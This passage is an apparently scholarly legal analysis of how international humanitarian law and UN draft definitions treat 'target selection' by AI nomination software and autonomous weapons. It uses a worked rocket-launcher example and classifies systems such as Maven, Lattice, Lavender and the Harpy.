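Sari reasons that if "identify" and "select" name different functions, they must describe different activities. Identifying an object produces information about it and gives it a status. Selecting, in this narrow sense, commits someone to one course of action over others. On that view, everything the software shows the officer is information, and nobody has selected a vehicle until the officer commits to striking it. The view is attractive because it makes clear that a person selected the target.

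Sari finds support for the narrow sense in Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, the rule on choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage. The objectives are already known to be military before anyone selects one, so selecting can't mean identifying them as military.

Article 57(3) gives less support to the view that the officer does the selecting. It concerns a choice among alternatives, and the officer in the example may never compare any. They open an entry, approve or reject it, and go on to the next. Only the software's ranking compares the candidates, but it ranks unverified matches, so it doesn't quite fit the article, which concerns established military objectives. Sari cites the article to show both that selecting ordinarily means choosing among alternatives and that it excludes identification. The article supports both points but doesn't settle which step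 in a process like this one is the selection.

In its 2019 trial judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander, the International Criminal Court explained directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". Sari takes this to mean that selecting is the same kind of decision as deciding to attack, which seems right, since an intended target implies a person with an intention. But the court named two acts, and if selecting a target already meant deciding to attack it, the second half of the phrase would add nothing. The court was also interpreting a crime, which only people can commit, so it had no reason to consider whether a machine might do some of the selecting.

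The United Kingdom's 2018 distinction between detecting and selecting also seems to support the final-choice reading. Nomination software, like the Phalanx in the British example, works within parameters that people have set, so by this test it detects targets rather than selecting them.

However, the UK was distinguishing following parameters from reasoning, not finding a target from approving it. This matches its unusually demanding definition of autonomy at the time, which Hayir quotes and which required a system to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". On this account, a Phalanx gun that shoots down a missile by itself has not selected the missile, even though nobody else singled it out. Under the Pentagon's 2012 wording, the gun has selected the missile because it determined what to engage. The UK's statement is therefore good evidence that detecting a target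 is not selecting it, but it does little to show that selection means the final decision.

Under the final-choice reading, the officer in the example selected all 36 targets and the software selected none, even though the software removed 19,960 of the 20,000 objects (99.8%) and the officer removed four. This reading makes some sense, because no missile would have flown without the officer's approval.

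But the answer would still be that the officer selected the targets if the officer had spent a week studying all 2,000 vehicles without any labels and picked 36, or if the software had shown only 36 and the officer had approved every one. If a missile then hit a truck carrying pipes, that answer would not help an investigator find out why the truck was on the list or what the software had left off it.

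It is also hard to say which choice is final. Sari points out that even narrow selection is a chain of choices. Someone chooses to submit an object to the candidate target list, someone else nominates it, and a commander approves it. In close combat, the people firing make the whole choice themselves. If the battery's crew refuses to fire at one of the 36 vehicles, a strict version of the final-choice reading implies that the officer never selected it.

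If earlier choices also count as selection, it is hard to exclude the software's cut-off, which sends 40 vehicles forward and holds 110 back. A defender of final choice can reply that whoever set the length of the list made that choice. But that person decided only how many vehicles would go forward, and the software picked which ones.

### The case for narrowing

Sari starts from the ordinary meaning of selecting, which requires a set of alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer some over the rest. Targeting staffs make such selections many times before an attack, and NATO's definition of targeting covers the whole process. Sari concludes that target selection should include identification and every decision to advance, drop or approve a candidate target.

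He credits the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof with noticing the ambiguity in 2017. She distinguished target selection as recognising a target from target selection as planning and developing one.

Sari's best evidence is the tasks that fit neither "identify" nor "select" in the narrow sense. Developing a target involves both gathering information and making choices. Quality control involves neither, since it checks whether information someone else gathered is reliable. Setting detection standards and building target profiles are choices about how later identification and selection will work.

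If a commander lowers the score threshold in the example, the software identifies more vehicles as launchers, although nothing about the vehicles has changed. The commander has chosen how much error to accept, but that choice appears on the screen as a fact about the vehicles. Calling the threshold only identification or only selection is therefore partly wrong.

The narrowing reading also invites a measurement of who did how much. Counting removed objects flatters the software, because it dropped 18,000 of them for not being vehicles, and nobody would have thought of attacking a haystack. A fairer measure compares the factor by which each step reduced the pool, using logarithms so that successive reductions add up. The pool shrank from 20,000 to 36, and the officer reduced it from 40 to 36, so the officer's share was

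ln(40/36) ÷ ln(20,000/36) ≈ 0.105 ÷ 6.32 ≈ 1.7%

Starting from the 150 matches instead, the share is about 7.4%. The officer did little of the narrowing on either count.

These figures measure how much of the sorting happened before the officer saw anything. They do not measure control, since the officer could have rejected all forty vehicles and the software could not have fired at any of them. They also do not measure how good the officer's judgement was, because the share would be 1.7% whether the officer chose the four rejected vehicles after careful study or at random.

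On this reading, the seventeenth vehicle had several selectors. They were the software, the officer, the developers who set the default threshold, the staff who sent the drones to that district and the commander whose priorities shaped the ranking. This does not excuse everyone involved, because an inquiry can still establish who set the threshold and who approved the strike. The law can also hold one person responsible for an attack however many people and machines helped to choose its target.

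Sari does not use the comparative sense entirely consistently. He says a mine selects nothing because it applies no criteria and makes no choice between alternatives, while the Harpy selects because it searches for signals and matches them against a library. But as he describes it, the Harpy attacks any signal that matches, so it separates hostile radars from everything else without having to prefer one hostile radar to another. If that is enough to count as selection, nomination software selects as soon as it has matched the 150 vehicles, before it ranks any of them.

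Putting this reading into a definition raises a bigger difficulty. If selection starts when NATO's political council approves broad sets of targets, no machine carries out all of it, and no weapon selects targets without human involvement. Sari accepts this. He argues that even in a truly autonomous weapon, neither identification nor selection is fully automated, so a definition should depend on which selection tasks people perform before they activate the weapon and which they leave to it. He would remove "identify" from the UN text, return to "select and engage" with "select" in its broad sense, and keep the exclusion for cases where people have determined the specific target.

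To support this, Sari considers the two kinds of system that the "and/or" draft would have covered. In the first, people select targets and the machine identifies and engages them, so people have chosen the targets in advance. In the second, people identify all the objects and the machine selects and engages. He argues that this machine only applies preset rules to objects people have already picked out, so it also strikes preselected targets.

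The argument about the second system is less convincing. Suppose that analysts identify 150 launchers and software, rather than a person, then chooses which 20 a battery will hit. In Article 57(3), selecting means choosing among known military objectives, so it seems odd to say that the software has selected nothing.

Sari also hopes that the broad reading will deal with rubber-stamping. If selecting means only the final approval, a person who approves whatever the machine proposes has done all of the selecting, and the system falls outside the definition. Under the broad reading, selecting means the whole process, and that person has done very little of it. But Sari keeps the exclusion for specific targets, so the officer's approvals still take the linked software and battery outside the definition unless a quick click is too little to count as determining a target. The broad reading doesn't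 specify how much the officer must do to meet that standard.

### Selecting without being a weapon

Sari writes that decision-support systems may perform many target selection functions but are not autonomous weapons. These claims are compatible because an autonomous weapon must engage targets as well as select them. Israel, which wanted a much narrower UN definition than Brazil did, argued similarly in March 2025 that a system that only identifies targets, or only selects them, is not a weapon system at all.

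When the software is linked to a battery, the combination does engage targets, so Sari has to rely instead on who determined the specific target. In the example the officer did, so the combination falls outside the definition even though software did most of the selection work.

How much selecting a machine does is a poor guide to whether it is an autonomous weapon. Sari places the Harpy at the conservative end of the range of automation because it looks for one kind of signal and strikes when it finds a match. On his account the Harpy is still an autonomous weapon, while the nomination software, which sorts 20,000 objects and ranks 150 of them, is not. Sari expects this pattern to continue for the foreseeable future because a weapon in flight has far less computing power and data than a headquarters. The machines that do the most selecting are therefore likely to be in headquarters, where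 a person receives their results.

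## When a human's approval of a strike amounts to selecting the target

Nomination software falls outside every definition of an autonomous weapon discussed so far because a person approves each strike. But none of the definitions sets a minimum standard for that approval, so an officer who studies a vehicle for ten minutes before clicking "approve" and one who clicks without looking have both approved the strike.

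A human's approval of a strike might have to meet up to five conditions to count as selecting the target. The officer may need to have a specific target in view, know more about it than the software's label, have time to think, be able to refuse, and decide close enough in time to the strike that the decision still fits the facts. A condition in a definition of autonomous weapons helps determine whether the system is one, while a condition in the law of war helps determine whether the attack is lawful. A condition that only commentators have proposed does not yet affect either question.

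| Condition | In the definitions? | In the law of war? |
|---|---|---|
| A specific target | Yes | Yes |
| Information beyond the label | No | Yes, as far as feasible |
| Time | No | Only through the word "feasible"; otherwise the demand comes from commentators |
| Power to refuse | Arguably, through words such as "determine" | Indirectly, since the duty falls on people with discretion |
| A judgment still valid at the strike | States disagreed about this in 2026 | Yes |

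### The duty to verify

Most of the legal conditions come from Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the targets are military objectives, that they are not civilian or specially protected, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking them. Some states, including Turkey, have not joined the Protocol, but Sari notes that the duty is also customary law, which applies whether or not a state has joined.

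Sari divides verification into four elements. Someone has to gather information about the possible target, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one considered in the other steps. Sari calls this last element individuation.

The software has gathered most of the information about the seventeenth vehicle on the officer's list. Its match score is a partial measure of how reliable that information is, but it can't be used to tell whether the software itself is badly calibrated. Staff decided long ago that enemy rocket launchers are military objectives, so the main legal question left is whether this vehicle is an enemy rocket launcher. Which vehicle will be hit isn't settled until the strike, because the missile has to hit the vehicle the officer looked at and not another that parked there afterwards.

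The duty is to make an effort to check that the target is a military objective. One of the ICRC's drafts would have made attackers "ensure" this, but the conference that negotiated the Protocol rejected that wording as unrealistic. A mistaken strike is therefore not automatically a breach, but a strike that happens to hit a real launcher can be one if nobody checked.

The most important part of Sari's account for nomination software is that the duty attaches to the particular object, not to its category. Writing for the Lieber Institute, he points out that someone can know rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van. The treaty's wording supports him, since it refers to "the objectives to be attacked". So does a 1958 ICRC draft, which required attackers to know that their objectives belonged to a military category and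 also to have "duly identified" them.

Courts have taken the same approach. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence could not rely on merely asserting that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The trial judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeals judges did not accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful.

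A statistic about the software therefore doesn't verify a target. If 85% of its nominations are correct, that describes the list as a whole, and the officer still has to check the seventeenth vehicle. The software's match for that vehicle is the right kind of evidence because it concerns that specific vehicle, but it may be weak.

### A specific target

This condition has the firmest basis because it appears in both the definitions and the law. The Pentagon classes a system as semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual targets or a specific group of targets. The ICRC asks whether a person chose the specific target, and paragraph 25 excludes a system when the personnel have determined the target.

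Sari thinks the UN text draws the line in the right place, because people can't verify an object before they know which object it is. The definition therefore depends on whether the officer was in a position to verify a particular target, while the law depends on whether anyone did, so an approval can meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

States don't fully agree on what counts as specific. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Norway told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that it understood the exclusion to cover only "one single highly individualized target" or one such group. Its example of a group was a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. Norway thought the exclusion would no longer apply if an operator had picked out enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield.

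This reading would have an odd effect on the rocket-launcher example. Under US policy, the officer who approves the whole list with one click has still selected every vehicle on it. On Norway's reading, the exclusion would not cover that click, because 40 vehicles scattered across a district are neither one target nor one group. It would presumably cover 40 separate approvals, each for its own strike. Israel, speaking the same morning, assumed that personnel could determine several "specific targets" at once. That seems the more natural view if the purpose is to find out whether people or the machine chose what to hit.

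### Information beyond the label

No definition specifies what the officer approving a strike must know about the target. Under the Pentagon's glossary, an operator could apparently select a target based only on a label, a score and a pair of coordinates.

Under the law of war, an officer needs more than a label and a confidence score. Sari notes that the US law of war manual lists several feasible precautions, beginning with a review of how accurate and reliable the supporting information is. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other. A screen that shows "rocket launcher, 0.93" gives the officer one type of information from one source and no way to check it. Formal positive identification doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Sari cites Ekelhof's observation that a force can sometimes establish it from a single source that doesn't show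 whether the object is a lawful target.

It is less clear that the officer must do the checking personally. Sari argues that Article 57 specifies who bears the duty but not what tools they may use to fulfil it. He would even let a machine carry out all four elements if it verifies targets reliably enough and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians. The ICRC disagrees. It accepts that machines can perform technical tasks but holds that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective.

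Sari's main argument against the ICRC is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon can't classify an object that nobody has found yet. This is a serious problem for autonomous weapons but not for nomination software, because the officer can see the object on the screen. An officer using the software can therefore at least follow the ICRC's rule, though one who treats the software's label as a legal finding has not followed it.

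In practice the two positions often lead to the same result. Sari accepts that if people can feasibly check a target themselves, and their check would give more certainty than the machine's, the duty to do everything feasible normally requires them to do it. For example, an officer who has a spare half hour and a second drone should use both to check the target.

### Time and the power to refuse

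The word "feasible" is also the law's only way of dealing with time. States generally understand it to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. An officer who learns that a launcher will fire on a town in two minutes has at most that long to decide, but an officer reviewing forty parked vehicles on a quiet afternoon can't use lack of time as an excuse.

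Armed forces are shortening the time people have to check a target, partly by choice. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the US admiral Brad Cooper as saying that AI turns work that took hours or days "into seconds", though he promised that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. It also reports that a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Much of the saved labour was presumably sorting data, not checking it. Still, if the output is the same, only a hundredth as many people might notice a mistake. The commentary in Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that a faster targeting cycle risks encouraging people to over-rely on outputs that nobody has verified.

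Suppose the officer has an hour for the forty vehicles, which is 90 seconds each. Whether that is lawful should depend partly on why there is only an hour. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia concluded, in Sari's account, that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and must direct forces to identify targets properly. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking all forty vehicles within the hour takes seven officers. A commander who had seven available but assigned only one created the shortage, and shouldn't be able to cite it as the reason proper checks weren't feasible.

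The definitions come closer to requiring a power to refuse. A person who cannot say no has hardly "determined" a target, as paragraph 25 puts it. The law of war reaches a similar result through its rules on who bears the duty. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commands could realistically carry out this duty. The British manual instead extends it to everyone from commanders-in-chief to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", and the test is whether the person has any discretion over how the attack proceeds.

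If a commander orders the officer to approve everything the software lists, the officer has no discretion. The commander gave the order before the list existed and knew of no particular vehicle, so the commander chose only a category, roughly "whatever the software takes for a launcher". The GGE's Chair recorded an understanding that choosing a category does not exclude a system from the definition. Nobody has determined the specific targets, so there is a good case that the linked software and battery are an autonomous weapon despite the officer's click. A government could still reply that the click is an "intervention by a human being", a phrase used without explanation in paragraph 25.

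Few commanders would give that order openly. But an officer who must justify every refusal in writing, but not approvals, may be in much the same position.

### A judgment that is still valid

On the morning of 1 September, the GGE debated whether the exclusion should apply only if personnel had determined the target "and the moment of engagement". The Chair had suggested adding the quoted words after Brazil's proposal on ageing assessments. Israel wanted them removed, arguing that people have already made the critical judgment once they have determined the target. China objected that operators of passively triggered weapons, which date back to the First World War, never know the moment in advance, so the addition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.

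Other states proposed different wording for the same idea. The United Kingdom preferred the "circumstances" of engagement, and the United States preferred the "timing of attack". Singapore replied that nobody can determine circumstances, since the weather may change and the enemy may do something unexpected. It suggested requiring personnel to "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack".

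Singapore's wording would suit nomination software well. An officer who approves a strike on a mobile launcher at noon can't know where it will be at four o'clock, but can anticipate that it may move and set a time when the approval expires.

The law of war is much clearer about timing. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues until the attack begins. The British manual requires forces to keep reviewing their target lists, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list doesn't discharge the duty. The Norwegian manual also requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. A vehicle that the officer approved at noon may therefore still count as a human-determined target under the definition, even when the law requires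 another check before a strike.

Outsiders may be unable to find out whether anyone took that second look. In February 2026, US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, note that four and a half months later the Department of Defense had made no official statement about the bombing.

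### The officer who approves everything

Because the definitions require so little of an approval, critics argue that a person who approves every target the machine proposes hasn't selected anything. Sari cites the Chair's summary of the March 2026 session for a version of this objection, that having a person rubber-stamp the machine's proposals is enough to keep the system from qualifying as an autonomous weapon.

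Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, call this person a "passive approver". They explain that the approver is supposed to matter because a decision-support system's misidentification of a target causes harm only if a human acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon's can lead immediately to a lethal strike. But if the human acts on every mistake, perhaps because people tend to defer to machines, the two systems do the same damage. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the distinction can be unclear in practice, depending on how a force deploys the system.

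One reply is that careless approval is a breach of duty and doesn't change what the system is. A pilot who bombs a building without checking what is inside may have broken the law, but the bomb did not select the building. Classifying systems by how carefully people use them would also be unworkable. The same software and battery would be an autonomous weapon during one officer's shift and not during the next, and a state has to review a weapon before it knows who will be on duty.

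Another reason to resist reclassification is that it might help the careless officer. If the machine is said to have selected the target, the officer can say the choice was never theirs. Sari quotes the June 2026 draft of the UN text, under which people remain accountable because "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". Treating the approval as a real decision that was made badly keeps the officer answerable for it.

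The reply is convincing when the officer could have done better, but less so when no officer could have. If the screen shows only labels and each entry disappears after three seconds, a careful officer would approve the same trucks as a careless one. The fault then lies in the design and affects every shift. A reviewer could test for it in advance by asking whether a competent officer with the same screen, time and authority could catch errors. None of the definitions includes this test, though "determines" in paragraph 25 could be read to allow it.

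The reply also depends on the duty having some force, but "feasible" is flexible enough that a government can say the pace of battle left no time for more checks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection will gradually weaken as states accept less human judgment and substitute probabilities for legal assessment. This could happen without any change to the rules, because what counts as feasible depends partly on what armed forces normally do.

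New rules on human control may not fill the gap. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations thought too weak. Some delegations argued that human control isn't part of existing law. Pakistan answered that the better question was whether the new safeguards could meet this century's challenges. In September, according to the United Nations' transcript, Turkey said that references to control and judgment create no legal standards beyond existing law. All of this wording concerns autonomous weapons, so none of it will apply to an officer whose approval keeps a system from being classed as one. The duty to verify therefore remains the main legal check on that officer.

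### Two officers and one list

In the rocket-launcher example, an approver can change a lot, but little of it affects the classification. Suppose 34 of the 40 vehicles on the list are launchers and the other 6 are civilian trucks. Officer A examines each entry and rejects three trucks and one launcher. Officer B approves all 40 entries without opening any. The last column shows the same battery firing at the listed vehicles by itself.

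| | Officer A | Officer B | No officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles attacked | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Launchers among them | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| Trucks among them | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Share correct | 92% | 85% | 85% |
| Autonomous weapon? | No | No | Yes |

Officer A halves the number of trucks attacked but also spares one launcher. Officer B gets the same results as the autonomous weapon. Yet both officers meet the formal test, because each approved specific vehicles before the battery fired. The objection about passive approvers is correct about the results, but the reply is also correct that B could have done what A did with the same equipment.

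The approval rates alone don't prove that A was careful or that B was careless. If all 40 vehicles had been launchers, a careful officer should also have approved all 40. An officer who rejected four entries at random would, like A, approve 90% of the list, but would reject an average of only 0.6 trucks, and 85% of the approvals would still be correct.

What sets A apart is which entries A rejected. There are 91,390 ways to pick 4 entries from 40. Of these, 680 include exactly three of the six trucks and 15 include four, so the chance of catching at least three by luck is

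(680 + 15) ÷ 91,390 ≈ 0.8%

A's rejections are therefore good evidence of judgment. Nobody can do this calculation during an operation, because nobody yet knows which vehicles are trucks, but a force could do it in training with lists for which the instructors know the answers. A commander would learn far more from that than from a log of approval rates.

B might argue that 85% is good enough, since states differ on how much certainty an attacker needs. In Sari's survey, Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and the United Kingdom gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial". France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, an attacker with even slight doubt should seek more information, but many reject this standard as unrealistic. Sari thinks there is no fixed threshold, because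 the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk that misidentification poses.

B can't rely on the list's 85% average to justify approving each vehicle, even though 85% would pass Norway's test. One vehicle on the list may have a 55% chance of being a launcher and another a 97% chance, and B doesn't know which is which because B didn't look. Even if B was fairly sure of the targets, B hadn't done everything feasible to check them, and A's work shows that checking was feasible.

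Neither officer can act on launchers that never appeared on the screen. The software matched 90 launchers but listed only 34. The other 56 are among the 110 matches it left out, and it failed to match 10 more. Even with unlimited time and perfect information about the 40 listed vehicles, an officer could reject all six trucks but could not add another launcher.

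## How existing target-recommendation systems are classified

All three definitions describe weapon systems, so a program on a headquarters server could fall outside them regardless of what it selects. In the rocket-launcher example, one can simply assume that the software stands alone or that it forms one system with a missile battery, but with real products, finding out which is true can be the hardest part of classifying them.

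### Weapons and weapon systems

No treaty defines "weapon" for the law of war as a whole, though some define one class, such as chemical weapons or cluster munitions. Sari nevertheless considers the meaning settled, because national manuals consistently define a weapon as something people design or intend to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Australia's guide to weapons reviews adds that the device may be "tangible or intangible", so software can be a weapon. Malicious code that destroys a turbine would presumably qualify. Nomination software produces a list, which causes no damage until somebody acts on it.

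A weapon system is the weapon plus whatever it directly needs to work, such as sensors, launchers, computers and communications links. States set its limits differently. Australia and Denmark include the equipment a weapon needs to function as intended. French doctrine more loosely describes interconnected equipment "linked by functional dependencies or the integration of different technologies". The US Navy's legal handbook excludes launch and delivery platforms, while Switzerland extends its legal reviews to platforms that can deploy weapons.

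Under any of these definitions, nomination software could be a component of a weapon system without being a weapon. India made the same distinction at the UN talks on 31 August 2026, saying that the technological components of these systems are not weapons in themselves and have more peaceful uses than military ones, according to the UN's automatic transcript.

### When a data link makes one system

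The software and the battery could be connected more or less tightly. In a loose arrangement, an officer reads coordinates off the software's screen and radios them to the battery. In a tighter one, the software sends each approved target straight to the battery's computer, which can also take targets from human observers. In an even tighter one, the battery has no sensors and can fire only at positions the software supplies.

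A battery that can't fire without the software clearly forms one system with it. The radio call clearly isn't enough to make them one system, because by that standard every telephone in a headquarters would be part of a weapon. The direct feed is harder to classify. The battery doesn't need the software, since observers can also supply targets, so the software is probably not a component under the Australian and Danish wording. It probably is one under the French wording, because the two machines exchange data and one determines where the other aims.

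Even the stricter wording depends on what the weapon is meant to do. A drone meant to fly to given coordinates works without nomination software. The same drone needs that software if it is meant to hunt for launchers and cannot recognise them by itself.

The UN drafters tried to settle this classification question with the word "integrated". Their November 2024 draft described an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, which the GGE on LAWS changed to a "functionally integrated combination" in December 2025. By June 2026, the text described weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". Read literally, this wording required the components to be integrated but no longer required it of the weapons.

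The United States objected to the phrase on 31 August. It proposed to describe components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to carry out the three tasks, and to add the words "with lethal force". It explained that the functions had to be integrated, whether functionally or formally, and that the new wording would make clear that the system performs them, not the individual components.

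That would have reassured people who worried that a classifier might count as an autonomous weapon just because it identifies things. But it would also have made it easier to treat separate machines as one system, since a server and a launcher hundreds of kilometres apart have integrated functions if the server's output is the launcher's input.

Russia wanted that result. It said the definition had to cover systems whose attack and command elements sit in separate units, and it preferred to put "functionally integrated" back in front of "combination". France likewise understood the text to cover components in one place or in several. According to the United Nations' transcript of the afternoon meeting, South Korea supported the American wording, and Germany and Colombia said they could be flexible. New Zealand cared only that the weapons and components "operate together" to enable the three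 functions. The paragraph the Group adopted four days later uses the phrase "operating together".

Under that phrase, the direct feed very likely makes the server and the battery one system, even though the battery could take targets from elsewhere. This matters little while an officer determines every target, because the combination then falls outside the definition anyway. Once the officer stops doing so, it matters a great deal, because nobody can then defend the arrangement by pointing out that the server has no missiles and the battery does not select targets itself.

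### Decision support and legal review

Sari argues that decision-support software is not a weapon because its outputs are cognitive and have no physical effect until a person acts on them. He cites a September 2021 paper in which the GGE's then Chair wrote that weapon systems with autonomy only in functions other than selecting and engaging targets "cannot be characterized as autonomous weapons systems". He also notes a different view in Mustafa Can Sati's 2026 doctoral thesis at Maastricht University, *Military AI Technologies under International Humanitarian Law*.

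Targeting software can arguably be called a weapon. Most manuals define a weapon by its designed or intended use, and a program that recommends targets may have no purpose except to lead to strikes. If the officer approves its recommendations by reflex, very little human judgment separates the program from the strike.

But a tank's laser rangefinder has no other purpose either, and it is a component of the tank's weapon system, not a weapon. Purpose alone also can't separate a target recommender from the training course that teaches officers to use it. Sari's argument is stronger, though his distinction has a weakness. Whether a human decision comes between the output and the strike depends on how a force sets up the software, so the same code can be decision support one day and not the next. Calling a product "decision support" is therefore no evidence that a person makes that decision.

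The label matters less for legal review than for classification. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", so software that is not a weapon might still need review. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar, argued for reviewing AI decision-support systems under Article 36 in a 2022 chapter in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, also considers what states must review when a means or method of warfare uses AI.

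A review of that kind could examine things that the definitions ignore, such as how often the software mistakes a truck for a launcher and whether an officer with that screen could notice. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners to explore attempts to encode the legal notion of reasonableness in software and to raise users' trust in its output through confidence scores. A review could cover these attempts too, and it should examine any score that exists partly to make officers trust the machine.

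A duty to review software could extend to every sensor and analytical tool armed forces use. That would be excessive for satellite navigation, but not for a program that nominates a particular vehicle or person for attack. States could limit the duty to such programs without changing the definition of a weapon. The duty would still not bind all states in the same way. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, told the GGE on 4 September that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to the United Nations' transcript.

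### Maven and Lattice

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense programme that applies computer vision to drone video, satellite images and other intelligence. Sari describes it as detecting, classifying and tracking objects, and giving human analysts annotations, such as a labelled box around a vehicle. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines such detections with other data on a shared screen, where staff can develop targets and submit them for approval. A person decides whether a labelled vehicle is worth treating as a target, and a commander or delegate decides whether to strike it. These functions are well documented in outline, because the programme is official and officers have discussed it publicly. There is much less public information on how often the detections are wrong in combat.

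Software can draw a labelled box around an object without nominating it as a target. If an analyst puts forward one of twenty labelled trucks, the analyst has nominated it and the software has only drawn attention to it. If the platform itself produces a ranked list of trucks to strike, it works like the software in the rocket-launcher example. Maven can plausibly do either, depending on which functions a unit uses, so "Maven nominates targets" is true of only some uses.

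Lattice, from the American company Anduril, combines data from many sensors to detect, track and classify objects, and shows the result as a common operating picture. Sari lists it with Maven among systems that do not directly generate physical effects. That fits the sensor side of the product, but he also quotes Anduril's description of a platform that integrates "thousands of sensors and effectors". Effectors are the parts that deliver force, such as missiles and armed drones.

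A Lattice installation with connected weapons could easily meet the UN's test of components operating together. Whether it is then an autonomous weapon depends on what a person must do before a weapon fires, which the product description doesn't make clear. Nearly all the evidence here is Anduril's own account of its product. That account shows fairly well what the company wants customers to be able to do, but it reveals little about how a particular force has configured its installation.

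### Habsora and Lavender

Two Israeli systems have drawn far more public debate, mostly over their use in Gaza. Human Rights Watch has assessed the risks that AI tools pose to civilians there.

Habsora, "the Gospel" in English, reportedly combines telephone data, imagery and locations to suggest targets to intelligence analysts. Sari's main source is a December 2023 article in *The Guardian* with a headline about Israel's use of AI "to select bombing targets". "Select" here has the identification sense, since the article describes a system that suggests targets to analysts.

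Press accounts also leave Habsora's place in the process unclear. Sari uses it as an example of software that helps validate a nomination by checking that a flagged telephone number is at a particular address, but he also cites reports that it generates suggestions. If it only checks addresses for numbers that analysts have already flagged, its role is fairly close to re-finding a chosen target, but its role is much larger if it also determines which numbers to flag. Habsora may do both, but the available reports don't show in what proportion.

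Lavender reportedly rates people instead of finding objects. In +972 Magazine's April 2024 investigation, which Klonowska cites in her thesis, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said the system scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said officers authorized strikes on people it had marked, sometimes after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

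The two accounts lead to different answers about selection. A database that analysts search for a name they already have doesn't select anybody. A program that scores a whole population and marks everyone above a cut-off does select people under the identification reading, and whoever sets the cut-off decides how many it marks. Lavender doesn't fire anything on either account. The reported twenty-second review time, if accurate, is strong evidence against the lawfulness of particular strikes, but it doesn't make the software a weapon.

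### Systems that carry their own weapons

An air-defence battery fired by an operator does much the same as nomination software, but it also includes a launcher. Its radar detects an aircraft or missile, and its computer classifies the object by features such as speed and course and ranks the threats on a screen. The operator decides which to engage. The American Patriot can work this way, but it also has an automatic mode in which it fires unless the operator stops it. States have operated such systems for decades, so there is strong evidence about their basic functions.

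The Phalanx ship-defence gun searches for targets, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement. According to Sari, it has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty states have adopted it. It has mostly been used against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians, which is one reason its autonomy caused little controversy for so long.

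The Harpy loitering munition flies to a preset area and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without human confirmation. People choose the area and the library, but they don't need to know which radar it will hit. The design is well documented, but design documents don't show what each munition struck.

Evidence of that second kind is thin for the Turkish Kargu-2, another loitering munition. A UN panel of experts reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and described a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even taken at face value, the account doesn't show that the munition developed and validated targets on board. But a munition can be an autonomous weapon without doing either. The Harpy does neither, and it is an autonomous weapon because it finds a match and strikes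 it.

An anti-radiation missile such as the American HARM also homes on radar emissions, and its hardware has a lot in common with the Harpy's. The difference is that, in the case considered here, the crew chooses a particular radar before launch, and the missile uses the emissions only to find that radar again and steer more accurately.

### The systems compared

The table uses the version of the identification reading that requires a match to a stored profile. It assumes that a person approves each target in Lattice, and it describes the Israeli systems as the press has reported them. The US column applies Directive 3000.09 to every system for comparison, although the directive doesn't bind Israel.

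| System | Selects: identification | Selects: final choice | Selects: narrowing | Autonomous weapon: ICRC | Autonomous weapon: US | Autonomous weapon: UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Yes | No | In part | No | No | No |
| Lattice | Yes | No | In part | No | No | Unsettled if a connected weapon can fire without approval |
| Habsora | Yes | No | In part | No | No | No |
| Lavender | Yes | No | In part | No | No | No |
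| Air-defence battery, operator fires | Yes | No | In part | No | No, semi-autonomous | Unsettled if it has an automatic mode |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile homing on a chosen radar | No | No | No | No | No, semi-autonomous | No |

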